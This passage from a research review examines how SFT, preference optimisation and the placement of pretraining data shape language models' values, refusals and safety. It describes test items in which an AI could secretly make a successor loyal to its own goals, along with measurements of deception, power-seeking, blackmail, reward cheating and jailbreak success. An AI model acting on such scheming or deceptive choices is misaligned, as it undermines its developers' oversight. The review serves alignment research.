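Starting from these SFT models, Bhatia and colleagues ran three kinds of preference optimization on two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, each with about 61,000 pairs of responses. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, DPO minimises

−log σ(β[log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))]),

where p is the probability the model gives a response, p₀ is the probability under the frozen starting copy, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. SimPO (simple preference optimization) has no frozen copy. It divides each log-probability by the length of the response and requires the chosen response to win by a fixed margin. PPO (proximal policy optimization) first trains a reward model on the pairs, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the model's own answers, with a penalty for moving away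 from the SFT model.

The paper concludes that preference optimization on such data causes "minimal to no value drift", but its own figures are less uniform. The table shows the change in support on three topics after training on UltraFeedback and on a second dataset, which the researchers built to contain strongly contrasting stances.

| Topic | UltraFeedback: PPO | UltraFeedback: DPO | UltraFeedback: SimPO | Contrasting pairs: PPO | Contrasting pairs: DPO | Contrasting pairs: SimPO |
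|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Climate action | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

(The paper doesn't name the model behind the UltraFeedback figures, but the discussion around them concerns Llama-3-3B after WildChat, which is the model in the right-hand columns.)

On UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20. Both changes are larger than the 0.15 shift in Llama-3-3B's support on immigration after SFT on Alpaca, which the paper counts as an example of SFT shaping values. SimPO also lowered the neutral share on immigration by 0.17, which reversed almost half of WildChat's 0.38 increase if both figures come from the same model. DPO fits the paper's claim better, since none of its changes on these topics exceeded 0.13. The paper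 also cites short drift times, but these are weak evidence because a nearly flat curve is close to its peak almost from the start. Ordinary preference data seem to have changed stances less than SFT did, but not always by a negligible amount.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to a low "value gap". In most pairs in both datasets, the chosen and rejected responses take almost the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. If both responses support climate action, for example, raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other has little net effect on the model's stance.

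To test this, they had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write one supporting and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. In one arm they labeled the supporting response as chosen, and in the other they swapped the labels, so both arms contained identical text. The next table shows the paper's results for Llama-3-3B after WildChat, averaged over all 11 topics.

| Method | Change in support when support was chosen | Change in opposition when opposition was chosen |
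|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| DPO | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| SimPO | 0.17 | 0.01 |

DPO can override the stances a model has after SFT. The paper describes DPO as amplifying stances that SFT already favoured and moving only partway toward the others, but these figures show a slightly larger average move toward opposition. On abortion, opposition rose by 0.90. Only SimPO shows a marked asymmetry.

DPO moved stances much further on the contrasting pairs than on UltraFeedback, but PPO moved support less on all three topics in the first table, and SimPO moved it less on two of them. The value gap therefore does not fully explain how far preference optimization moves stances. One possible reason for the mixed results is that UltraFeedback has over six times as many pairs, which allowed many more updates. DPO's learning rate was also 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, so smaller steps could account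 for some of the gap between the methods. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty and SimPO's to its margin. Weakening PPO's penalty did allow larger drifts, but changing SimPO's margin made little difference.

PPO did not preserve stances in every setting, either. In a model with SFT on Alpaca, when opposition was the chosen stance, PPO raised opposition by an average of 0.36 and DPO raised it by 0.27. The paper reports identical drift magnitudes for Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B in this setting, so at least one of the two tables must be wrong, and it is unclear which model the figures describe.

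A result from much larger models supports the emphasis on SFT. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Engels, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) applied Gemini's SFT to pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models. The SFT-only models behaved much like the production models on alignment dilemmas, and they gave unsafe replies, refused harmless requests and cheated at a coding task about as often. The researchers did not expect this result and do not extend the claim to other model families. They credit pretraining and SFT together because the comparison can't separate their effects.

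Knowing which stage produced a trait also doesn't show which data caused it. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, a follow-up from the same team, reports that removing SFT examples with an undesirable trait often doesn't remove the trait from the model.

### Ranking Olmo 3's values

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026) tracks Olmo-3-7B-Instruct through all of its post-training, and the longer *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) gives the details. The model goes through two rounds of SFT, first on written-out reasoning and then on ordinary assistant responses, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning. Including the base model, there are five checkpoints.

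The questions come from a test of 43,960 queries that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. Each query forces an implicit choice between two values. In an example from *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (Hua, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a volunteer helping the police with a cold case asks how to recover files from a suspected child predator's wiped hard drive. The two values are "legal justice" and "experience sharing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined and referred the user to forensics experts. The judge scored this response 2 out of 6 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing, so legal justice wins the match.

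Sun and colleagues grouped the test's more than 3,000 values into 265 and turned the match results into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, the same kind of model that underlies Elo ratings in chess. Each value i gets a score θᵢ, and the probability that value i beats value j is

1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

Two values with equal scores should each win half of their matches against each other. For GPT-4.1-mini, Hua and colleagues give "dramatic craft" a score of 1.71 and "narrative restraint" −0.02, so dramatic craft should win 85% of the time. For Grok-4, the scores are 3.69 and −3.41, and the probability is 99.9%. Fitting the statistical model means finding the scores that make the observed results most likely.

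Only the differences between scores matter, so a value can fall in the ranking because others rose. The method also assumes that a model's preferences are consistent (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) and do not depend on context. On matches that Hua and colleagues left out of the fit, the scores predicted the winner 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 but 62.4% for o4-mini. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

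Olmo 3's ranking changed most in the second round of SFT and in DPO, less in the first round of SFT, and least in reinforcement learning. Values related to safety, such as "trauma responsiveness" and "age & developmental appropriateness", rose during SFT, which includes explicit safety data. They then fell during DPO, while values the researchers class as non-safe, such as "luxury" and "sexual freedom & pleasure", rose. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning changed the ranking little because it rewarded only answers that a program could verify.

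Studies of the earlier OLMo 2 also found changes after SFT. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) examines the values in models' reasoning about conflicts between social roles. In family scenarios, benevolence accounted for 37% of these values in the base model, 64% after SFT and 83% in the final model. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) altered the activations of OLMo 2 32B to induce a positive or negative internal state, then tested whether the model's choices followed that state. The link between state and choices grew much stronger during DPO, although the direction in activation space that represents the state had barely changed since pretraining.

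### Refusal as a confounder

A change in one habit can move many values in such a ranking at once. In the cold-case example, Claude's refusal decided the match. If training made a model decline more requests of every kind and changed nothing else, values expressed by refusing would win more matches and values expressed by answering fully would lose more. The ranking would then seem to show dozens of separate changes in values.

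To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each value a refusal score. The test includes model responses for each value, graded from strongly opposing it to strongly favouring it. The refusal score is the share of the most favourable responses that are refusals. It is high for "intellectual property rights", for example, because the response that best respects them is often a refusal. Among 12 leading models, value rankings often correlated strongly with these scores. The correlation was positive for Claude models and negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

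The researchers then made a second version of the test, using queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse and model responses that contained no refusals. Changes in Olmo 3's values on the new test still correlated with the refusal scores from the old one, but less strongly. A shared tendency toward caution therefore seems to link these values even when the model answers every question. In the short paper, Sun and colleagues conclude that most of the change during DPO came from the model becoming less likely to refuse. The reported fall in safety-related values may then largely mean that the model refused less often.

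### Predicting the changes from the data

If value changes come from the content of the training data, researchers should be able to predict them without training the model. Sun and colleagues predicted the changes from DPO in four steps.

1. They ran the SFT model on the chosen and rejected responses in each pair and subtracted the activations for the rejected one from those for the chosen one.
2. They used the test's example responses to find a direction in activation space for each value.
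3. They took the dot product of each pair's difference with each value's direction, which is large when the pair favours that value, and averaged over the dataset.
4. They ranked the values by this average and compared the result with the changes they had measured after DPO.

The rank correlation was 0.741, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. But if most of the real change was a drop in refusals, a method that detects only whether the data favour refusing could score well without distinguishing between values. In the longer version, which covers more models and datasets, the researchers call their prediction results "somewhat inconclusive". Activations worked better for DPO, while ordinary text embeddings, which don't depend on the model being trained, worked better for SFT. Running the method on 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions.

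The contrast between chosen and rejected responses does not always predict how training will change a model's values. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the chosen responses are safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicts a safer model, but Olmo 3 became less safe. The researchers' explanation is that even the chosen responses were much less safe than what the SFT model would have written by itself. In another test, they swapped the chosen and rejected labels in a smaller version of Olmo 3's own preference data. The swapped labels, which favoured refusal, changed the model's values more than the original labels did. Apparently, training could more easily strengthen the caution that SFT had taught than reverse it.

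Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took on a harder task in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained models on one value at a time and tried to predict how this would affect 65 others. The best activation-based methods reached a correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.05 for methods that used only written descriptions of the values. The researchers estimate that the highest achievable correlation is about 0.89, which leaves much of how values influence one another unexplained.

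### What Olmo 3's preference data teach

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, analysed the same preference data, which Ai2 publishes as Dolci. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into many features, some of which match recognisable concepts. They measured whether each group of related features appeared more in the chosen or the rejected responses. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and checked whether the same features became more or less common in its own answers. Predictions from the preference data accounted for 90% of the variation between feature groups, or 58% when the researchers made separate predictions for particular kinds of prompts.

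The analysis found pairs in which the chosen response complies with a harmful request. Models refused fewer harmful requests after DPO than after SFT, and also fewer harmless ones, which suggests a general drop in refusals. The researchers saw this in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B. Ai2 (2026) attributes part of the increase in harmful compliance to pairs whose rejected response discouraged the model from answering. OLMo 2 had shown a similar pattern. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes harmful requests with a formatting instruction attached, such as a request for false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words, which the SFT checkpoint refused but the DPO checkpoint complied with.

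Bhalla and colleagues also added a term to the DPO objective that rewards refusing harmful requests. The resulting models refused more of these requests than models trained with ordinary DPO and kept much of DPO's gain in ability. This shows that the training signal within the stage affects refusal, but not how much the complying pairs contributed, because the added term can push a model further toward refusal than the original data would.

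Even within one pipeline, the stage that matters most depends on the disposition. On general sycophancy tests, by contrast, Llama-3.1-8B already scored high after SFT on Olmo 3's data, and DPO changed the score only slightly.

### Why the studies disagree about DPO

The contrast between chosen and rejected responses is a plausible explanation. Few pairs in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF differ in political stance, while Dolci contains pairs that differ in whether the response refuses. Three further results support this explanation.

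- The difference is unlikely to come from the model family. Bhatia and colleagues used Llama 3 models, and Goodfire's Llama 3.1 models lost refusals when trained on Dolci.
- For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tried SFT on only the chosen responses from the preference data. Performance fell on every task they tested, while DPO on the full pairs improved the model. The useful signal was therefore in the comparison, at least for abilities.
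- Liu, Bhatia and colleagues searched six existing preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, for pairs in which one response clearly fits a given value better. They assembled 4,000 such pairs for each of 49 values and ran DPO on each set separately. This consistently moved models toward the intended value, so ordinary preference data can shift values once someone selects the pairs for contrast.

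The explanation is still incomplete because none of these studies measured the value gap in Dolci with the method that Bhatia and colleagues applied to the other datasets. The failure on HH-RLHF's harmlessness data also shows that a model can move in the opposite direction from the contrast.

The two studies may also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In the UltraFeedback results, the neutral share fell by 0.05 to 0.24 for all three methods on all three topics. The judge counts refusals as neutral, so some of this could be the same decline in refusals that Sun and colleagues found in Olmo 3. That decline shows up as a modest change in stance on a questionnaire about political positions, but it looks like a broad change in values in a ranking where refusals decide many matches. Putting the 550 questions to Olmo 3's released checkpoints would be an easy way to test this.

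### What a fixed order leaves open

In all of these studies, preference training comes after SFT, and each stage has its own data and method. When safety-related values fall during Olmo 3's DPO stage, the cause could be Dolci's pairs, DPO's objective, DPO's position after SFT, or some combination. Bhatia and colleagues varied the data and the method within a stage, and Goodfire altered the objective, but neither changed the order of the stages. Similarly, reinforcement learning may have changed Olmo 3's values so little because of its tasks or because it came last.

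The change in values attributed to a stage can depend heavily on the stage's position. Suppose a base model supports a policy in 20% of its answers, and training on either the SFT data or the preference data alone would raise this to 80%. If SFT comes first, a tracking study will attribute a rise of 60 percentage points to SFT and none to preference optimization. If preference optimization comes first, the study will attribute the whole rise to that stage instead. The final model supports the policy in 80% of its answers in either order, so the schedule effect is zero, but the two tracking studies would lead to opposite conclusions about which stage sets the model's values.

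The effect of a stage can also depend on what came before it. SimPO moved Llama-3-3B toward support but barely toward opposition, and Olmo 3's preference data changed the model's values more when the labels favoured the caution it had learned in SFT. Researchers can test this dependence directly by changing the order of the stages, as some have done with DPO and GRPO.

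## Moving the same material earlier or later in base-model training

Researchers can reorder post-training stages without changing the base model. To test whether it matters when material enters pretraining or midtraining, they have to repeat part or all of a much longer run, and few have done so with material about values or safety. They disagree on the best time to introduce it, with answers that include the first token, a point between a fifth and three fifths of the way through, and the last billion tokens.

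### Two precursors

In an early attempt at this kind of experiment, Biderman and colleagues retrained several Pythia models from late checkpoints, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining data. The retrained models showed less gender stereotyping, so changing only the last part of pretraining was enough to shift a social bias. But because the original models never saw the altered text, the experiment measured the effect of changing late content and couldn't show whether the timing mattered.

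*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing timing by comparing models that learned from human preferences during pretraining with models that learned from them only in later fine-tuning. According to the summary in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), the models that learned preferences during pretraining produced less toxic text, at a scale of about 100 million parameters. However, a preference signal applied throughout pretraining covers much more text than one added afterwards, so the models differed in the amount of preference training as well as its timing.

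### Starting safety data at 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

Sam and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each of educational web pages, code, maths and synthetic text. They took their safety data from an earlier project, which had processed harmful web pages in three ways. It rewrote some to keep the facts but explain the danger, and turned the worst into conversations in which an assistant declines a request. It also inserted a special warning token into harmful text, with a 5% chance at each position, so that a model would learn to predict the token near unsafe content.

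One model trained on the safety data from the start, a second after 20% of the tokens, and a third after 60%. The second and third models saw only safe text until then. A fourth model saw only safe text throughout, as it would if a developer filtered out harmful pages without replacing them.

The researchers then attacked the models with harmful requests and generated answers in two ways. Ordinary sampling picks each token at random from the ten most likely. SafeBeam keeps ten candidate answers going at once and discards the half with the highest predicted probability of being followed by the warning token. The table shows which starting point made the model safest.

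| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning with some safety examples | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on school maths | About 20%, with 0% also doing well | 0% |
| Attack with an optimised suffix | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

(In the last row, an algorithm searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request.)

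Under ordinary sampling, the base model that saw only safe text was the least safe of the four. The best time to introduce safety data could also depend on how the researchers generated answers, even with the same weights. Sam and colleagues explain the SafeBeam results by the quality of the warning signal, which a model must predict accurately for the search to work. In support, they trained a simple classifier on the models' activations and found that it separated safe from unsafe text best when safety data was present from the start of training. That fits the first three rows but not the fourth, where SafeBeam worked better after a delayed start. To explain the ordinary sampling results, they hypothesize that safety data may integrate more deeply once a model has a stable grasp of language.

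Under ordinary sampling, models with an earlier start complied with harmless requests slightly more often, so caution on harmless requests does not explain the pattern. These models also did a little better on general benchmarks, averaging 37.2% with a start at 0% of training and 35.6% with a start at 60% of training.

Starting the safety data earlier also meant training with it for longer. The mixture included safety data for 600 billion tokens of training in the first arm, 480 billion in the second and 240 billion in the third. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that quantity alone cannot explain the results because more safety data did not consistently produce a safer model. That rules out the possibility that more is always better, but an intermediate amount could still be best. If 480 billion tokens of the modified mixture were better than either 240 or 600 billion, the same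 pattern would appear even if timing had no effect. An arm that included safety data from 0% to 80% of training would use the same amount as the arm that began at 20%, so comparing them could separate the effect of timing from that of amount.

The reported spread for ordinary sampling covers five random seeds, while the SafeBeam results have no spread because the search is deterministic. The sampling spread therefore seems to reflect variation in the generated answers, and does not measure how much a second pretraining run would differ.

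### Stories about AI conduct, throughout or only near the end

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model trained on text about AI systems behaving well or badly will behave the same way when told that it is an AI. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained on another 50 billion.

The researchers measured misalignment with 4,174 questions that offer a choice between two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. They averaged the results over eight versions of each question, combining four wordings with both orders of the answers. For 2,671 of the questions, other language models wrote synthetic documents about AIs in similar situations, such as news articles, research papers and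 film summaries. Each of these questions had about 2,800 documents in which the AI takes the aligned action and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one.

The researchers added one kind of document or the other on one of three schedules. In the "throughout" arms, these documents made up about 1% of both pretraining and midtraining data. In the midtraining arms, they made up about 1% of midtraining data only. In the final-stretch arms, training continued after midtraining for another billion tokens, half from synthetic documents and half from repeated midtraining data. All models then received the same SFT and DPO. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions. Post-trained models were tested without a system prompt.

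| Documents added | Placement | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Aligned | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned | Midtraining | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Aligned | Final stretch | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned | Midtraining | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 44.6% |
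| Misaligned | Final stretch | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 45.7% |

The base models show a strong recency effect. With both kinds of document, later placement changed the model more, even though the "throughout" arms had eleven times as many synthetic tokens. The pattern is less consistent after post-training. The aligned final-stretch model went from almost no misaligned choices to 15.2%, while the aligned "throughout" model, which had seemed the weakest of the three before post-training, had the lowest rate.

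The difference between 13.2% and 15.2% is too small to support a preference for either placement. The standard errors across prompt versions are 1.5 and 0.7 points, and the researchers trained only one model per condition, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The order also reversed when they repeated the experiment on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The "throughout" model then made misaligned choices 15.6% of the time and the final-stretch model 11.9%. Tice and colleagues conclude that developers can get most of the benefit late, which is convenient because they can then start from an existing base model.

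The midtraining and final-stretch arms have the same dose, so they make a better test of timing. Later placement did better, scoring 15.2% against 24.2% with unfiltered text and 11.9% against 20.4% with filtered text (lower is better). But in the final stretch, the documents also made up half of the data instead of 1%, and the learning rate rose and fell once more. The gap between the models trained on filtered text nearly disappeared, at 12.6% and 12.4%, when a system prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

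Adding misaligned documents throughout training lowered the post-trained model's rate of misaligned choices to 26.9%, compared with 34.9% for the model with no added documents. Adding the same kind of document only near the end raised the rate by about 10 points. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, and they cite other work with a similar finding. The model that saw misaligned documents throughout had also become markedly less misaligned during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, while still training on them at the same rate. The researchers could not explain this drop.

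The documents describe situations much like those in the test, so the models may have only rehearsed particular answers. The researchers held back 1,503 textbook-based questions and generated no documents for them. After post-training, the aligned models scored 9.6% (throughout), 21.6% (midtraining) and 12.6% (final stretch) on these questions, compared with 29.2% without added documents, so the effect extends to new questions in the same format. It may not extend much further, because misalignment fell much less when the researchers instead midtrained models on fiction with kind AI characters, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the hero an AI companion. They say one possible reason is that their main documents resemble the test.

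After further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, each model stayed close to the level it had reached at the end of post-training. However, fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice made all four main models broadly misaligned, including the one with aligned documents throughout. No pretraining condition gave consistent protection.

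### Value reflections from the first token or in midtraining

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) matched the amount of material across conditions more carefully. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, they wrote a 35-article constitution on topics such as honesty, autonomy and harm. A language model then used the constitution to write a short first-person comment, which the researchers call a reflection, on each of 51.4 million pretraining documents, about 10% of the total. Half of the selected text, by token count, came from documents that a classifier had marked as harmful, and half from a random sample of the rest. The reflections average 53 tokens. Each begins with a special assistant token, which also opens the trained model's answers in post-training.

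They trained models at two scales, 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and 3 billion parameters on 500 billion. The main arms were:

- **Plain:** ordinary pretraining with no reflections.
- **Early:** reflections inside their documents from the first token onward.
- **Late:** ordinary pretraining, then all the reflections during midtraining.
- **Both:** reflections throughout, then all of them again in midtraining.

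(A fifth arm, trained with harmful documents filtered out, served as another baseline.)

The late arm poses a problem. A reflection makes sense only next to its document, so the documents have to come back in midtraining, and the late model would then train on them twice. Minder and colleagues solved this by masking the loss. For a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, and so on, the training loss is

−Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

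where the mask mₜ is 1 for tokens the model has to learn to predict and 0 for tokens that serve only as context. Take a document of 1,000 tokens with a reflection of 53. The early model meets both together, with a mask of 1 on all 1,053 tokens. The late model first learns to predict the 1,000 tokens of the bare document. In midtraining the document returns with a mask of 0 and the reflection with a mask of 1, which adds 53 tokens. Both models have then trained on the same 1,053 tokens. In the early arm, the researchers also prevented the rest of the document from attending to the reflection, so that predicting ordinary text never depended on having seen the comment.

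This is the closest match between early and late placement in any of these experiments, but not a perfect one. Each reflected document took up a whole training sequence, most of which was padding, so the late model's midtraining at the larger scale took 72,895 steps instead of the roughly 25,000 it replaced. The late model was also trained on all its reflections while the learning rate was falling to zero.

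The early model also learned each document and its reflection together, while the late model learned them at separate times. An ablation at the smaller scale suggests this could matter. When the researchers gave a model reflections from the start but masked the loss on harmful documents, it followed the constitution about as poorly as the plain model. But the ablated model never learned to predict the harmful documents, so it is not an exact match for the late model.

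All arms then received the same SFT on 300,000 conversations, with responses from a model with the constitution in its instructions. The researchers tested the resulting models in three ways. In the first test, which has 678 items, the model must pick the one action out of four that complies with the constitution, without seeing the constitution. The second uses moral dilemmas that the training data never targeted, and measures how often the model picks an option involving deception, power-seeking or other risky behaviour. The third measures how often jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusals) succeed on eight benchmarks.

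| Early model's advantage over the late model | 1.7B, 100 billion tokens | 3B, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risky choices in new dilemmas | About 4 points | 19 points |
| Hardest constitution items | About 7 points | 14 points |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | None | None |

At the larger scale, the late model chose risky options in the dilemmas about as often as the plain model, so adding the reflections only in midtraining had no measurable benefit there. Adding them only in midtraining was enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks, since the late model resisted them at least as well as the early one and every model trained on the reflections did better than the baselines.

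The early models also ranked truthfulness and justice first, while the plain and late models ranked learning and creativity first. The two models that had reflections from the start ordered 75% and 65% of value pairs as the constitution implies, compared with 28–32% for the rest, but with only 16 values, none of these figures differs significantly from chance. However, in the category of dilemmas about accepting human correction, the plain model made the fewest risky choices.

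The early advantage's growth with scale is suggestive, but it rests on only two scales. Parameters and training tokens both increased between them, so either could be responsible. Each arm is a single run, and the confidence intervals cover variation between test items but not between training seeds. At the smaller scale, all five arms made risky choices between 62.7% and 67.0% of the time, and the 4-point difference could easily be noise.

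### The early advantage needs matching post-training

Minder and colleagues also tested the models before SFT and found very little difference between them. At the end of pretraining, the early model chose the constitution's option on 52.1% of items and the plain model on 49.3%, a gap that could be chance (p = 0.23). After the same SFT, the scores were 66.7% and 55.2%. On the dilemmas, the gap grew from 2.8 points to 18.2. The question formats differ before and after SFT, so the absolute scores are not comparable, but the gaps between models are informative. This is a latent effect, and tracking only the pretraining checkpoints would have missed most of it.

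The early model had an advantage on the dilemmas only when the SFT responses were written in the voice of the reflections. It lost this advantage when the researchers used the same prompts with the source datasets' original responses, which are not in that voice. They attribute this to what they call persona binding. In their account, pretraining teaches a model many characters, including one that comments on texts in light of the constitution, and SFT has to attach the assistant to that character. Most of the effect came from the style and content of the responses. Using the same assistant token in both stages made little difference by itself.

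A second test suggests that something from pretraining does carry over into the assistant's answers. The SFT responses cite articles of the constitution by number. The researchers removed every SFT example that cited a given article, trained on the rest, and then tested the model on prompts that would normally call for that article. Averaged over five articles, the early model still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate. The plain model, which had not seen the article in training, never cited it.

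They also continued training on 60,000 chemistry examples. All models did worse on the constitution items and the dilemmas, but those with early reflections still scored higher than the others. Resistance to jailbreaks fell sharply in every arm. The success rate for one set of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original SFT data brought that rate back to about 2% in all arms and reversed most of the other losses.

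### Late documents followed by reinforcement learning

None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, which developers of reasoning models rely on heavily. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested a model that did go through it, one the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model. They trained one on 230,000 of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of misaligned ones, with no other data mixed in. The third skipped this step. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on maths, code and reasoning problems, without any safety training.

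On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the model trained with aligned documents did best and the one trained with misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and all the scores were much higher. The differences shrank further on the textbook questions.

The results were different on seven tests in chat format, which covered compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations, blackmail and other behaviour. On five of the tests, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same. The model trained on aligned documents did better on blackmail, while the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well on every test as the model trained without either set of documents. The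 researchers suggest that training on any documents about alignment may have made the topic more prominent, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

In agentic tests, where the model carries out tasks and can cheat or break rules covertly, the three averages did not differ significantly. Additional reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the choice of documents did.

OpenAI varied the content of the documents but trained on them at only one point, so the experiment does not measure the effect of timing. It shows that one kind of late material had little lasting influence outside situations resembling the documents. The researchers note that the influence might last longer if the documents came earlier, and that 340 million tokens might be too few.

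### Why early, middle and late can each look best

Differences in the amount of material account for some of the disagreement. Sam and colleagues' earliest arm had two and a half times as much training with safety data as their latest one, and Tice and colleagues' "throughout" arm had eleven times the synthetic tokens of the other two. Only two comparisons hold the amount roughly constant. Later placement did better in Tice and colleagues' comparison, while earlier placement did better on the dilemmas in Minder and colleagues'.

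These two results are compatible because the experiments compared different parts of training. One compared midtraining, the last tenth of the run, with a short burst at the very end, and the other compared the whole run with midtraining. In both, material that appeared only in midtraining had the least effect on choices in dilemmas after post-training. Early placement gives a model many more contexts in which to connect the material with everything else it learns, and placement at the very end benefits from recency. Midtraining may have too little of either advantage, but this is a guess from two experiments that used different documents, and nobody has tested all three placements at a matched dose.

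The best timing also depends on which outcome is measured. Sam and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests and found that starting at the very beginning was usually not best under ordinary sampling. Minder and colleagues also found no early advantage in resistance to jailbreaks, and suggest that recent exposure to the reflections strengthened the refusals that SFT then taught. They did find an early advantage on choices between values, which Sam and colleagues did not test. Another of their experiments supports this distinction between refusal and values. When Minder and colleagues removed the direction in activation space that controls refusal from each model, resistance to jailbreaks broke down in every arm, but the early models kept most of their lead on the dilemmas and the constitution items. A developer who judges placement by jailbreak tests alone could therefore conclude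 that late placement is good enough and miss an effect on values.

Tice and colleagues did test on dilemmas, and the model that saw their documents throughout base-model training had no reliable lead over the one that saw them only in the final stretch. The most likely explanation is a mismatch between their pretraining and post-training data. Their documents deal with deception and the pursuit of power by AIs, while their SFT and DPO data came from Olmo 3's recipe, whose safety examples deal mainly with dangerous or toxic requests. They blame this mismatch for the rise in misaligned choices that some of their best base models showed after post-training. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of placing material early also disappeared on dilemmas when the SFT responses did not match the reflections. Repeating Tice and colleagues' comparison with post-training data about the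 same situations as the documents would show whether the mismatch hid a stronger early advantage.

Scale explains less of the difference between the two studies' results. Minder and colleagues would have found almost no effect of timing on the dilemmas if they had stopped at 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, so negative results from small models deserve some suspicion. But Tice and colleagues' models were more than twice as large as Minder and colleagues' largest and had slightly more training data, and early placement still showed no clear advantage, so size alone evidently does not produce one.

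### The objection that post-training outweighs pretraining

The timing of pretraining data matters little in practice if post-training determines a model's values anyway. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* makes roughly this argument. The group, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, was answering critics who feared that stories about dangerous AI would produce dangerous AI. It considers pretraining a minority influence on a model's alignment.

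- Claude behaves like the assistant its developers trained it to be, although the internet contains far more text about other kinds of character, including hostile robots.
- In an Anthropic experiment, documents claiming that Claude often cheats to earn reward did make it cheat more, but fairly simple post-training removed most of the tendency.
- Reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of computing power. The group expected it to reach half by 2026, while conceding that no formal argument links a stage's share of compute to its share of a model's values.

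Differences from earlier training survived post-training in two studies, contrary to the strongest version of this objection, that post-training wipes out whatever came before. After identical SFT and DPO, Tice and colleagues' models still ranged from 13.2% to 45.7% misaligned choices. Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in SFT from 0% to 60%. The early models scored better on values at every share, and the scores changed little. Adding safety examples did reduce jailbreaks, with most of the reduction coming from raising the share from 0% to 5%.

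However, both experiments used fairly little post-training. Tice and colleagues' SFT covered about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of the base-model training total, and Minder and colleagues' covered about 145 million, or 0.03%. Neither resembles a pipeline in which reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining. OpenAI's experiment comes closer, and in it the documents' effect mostly disappeared outside familiar situations.

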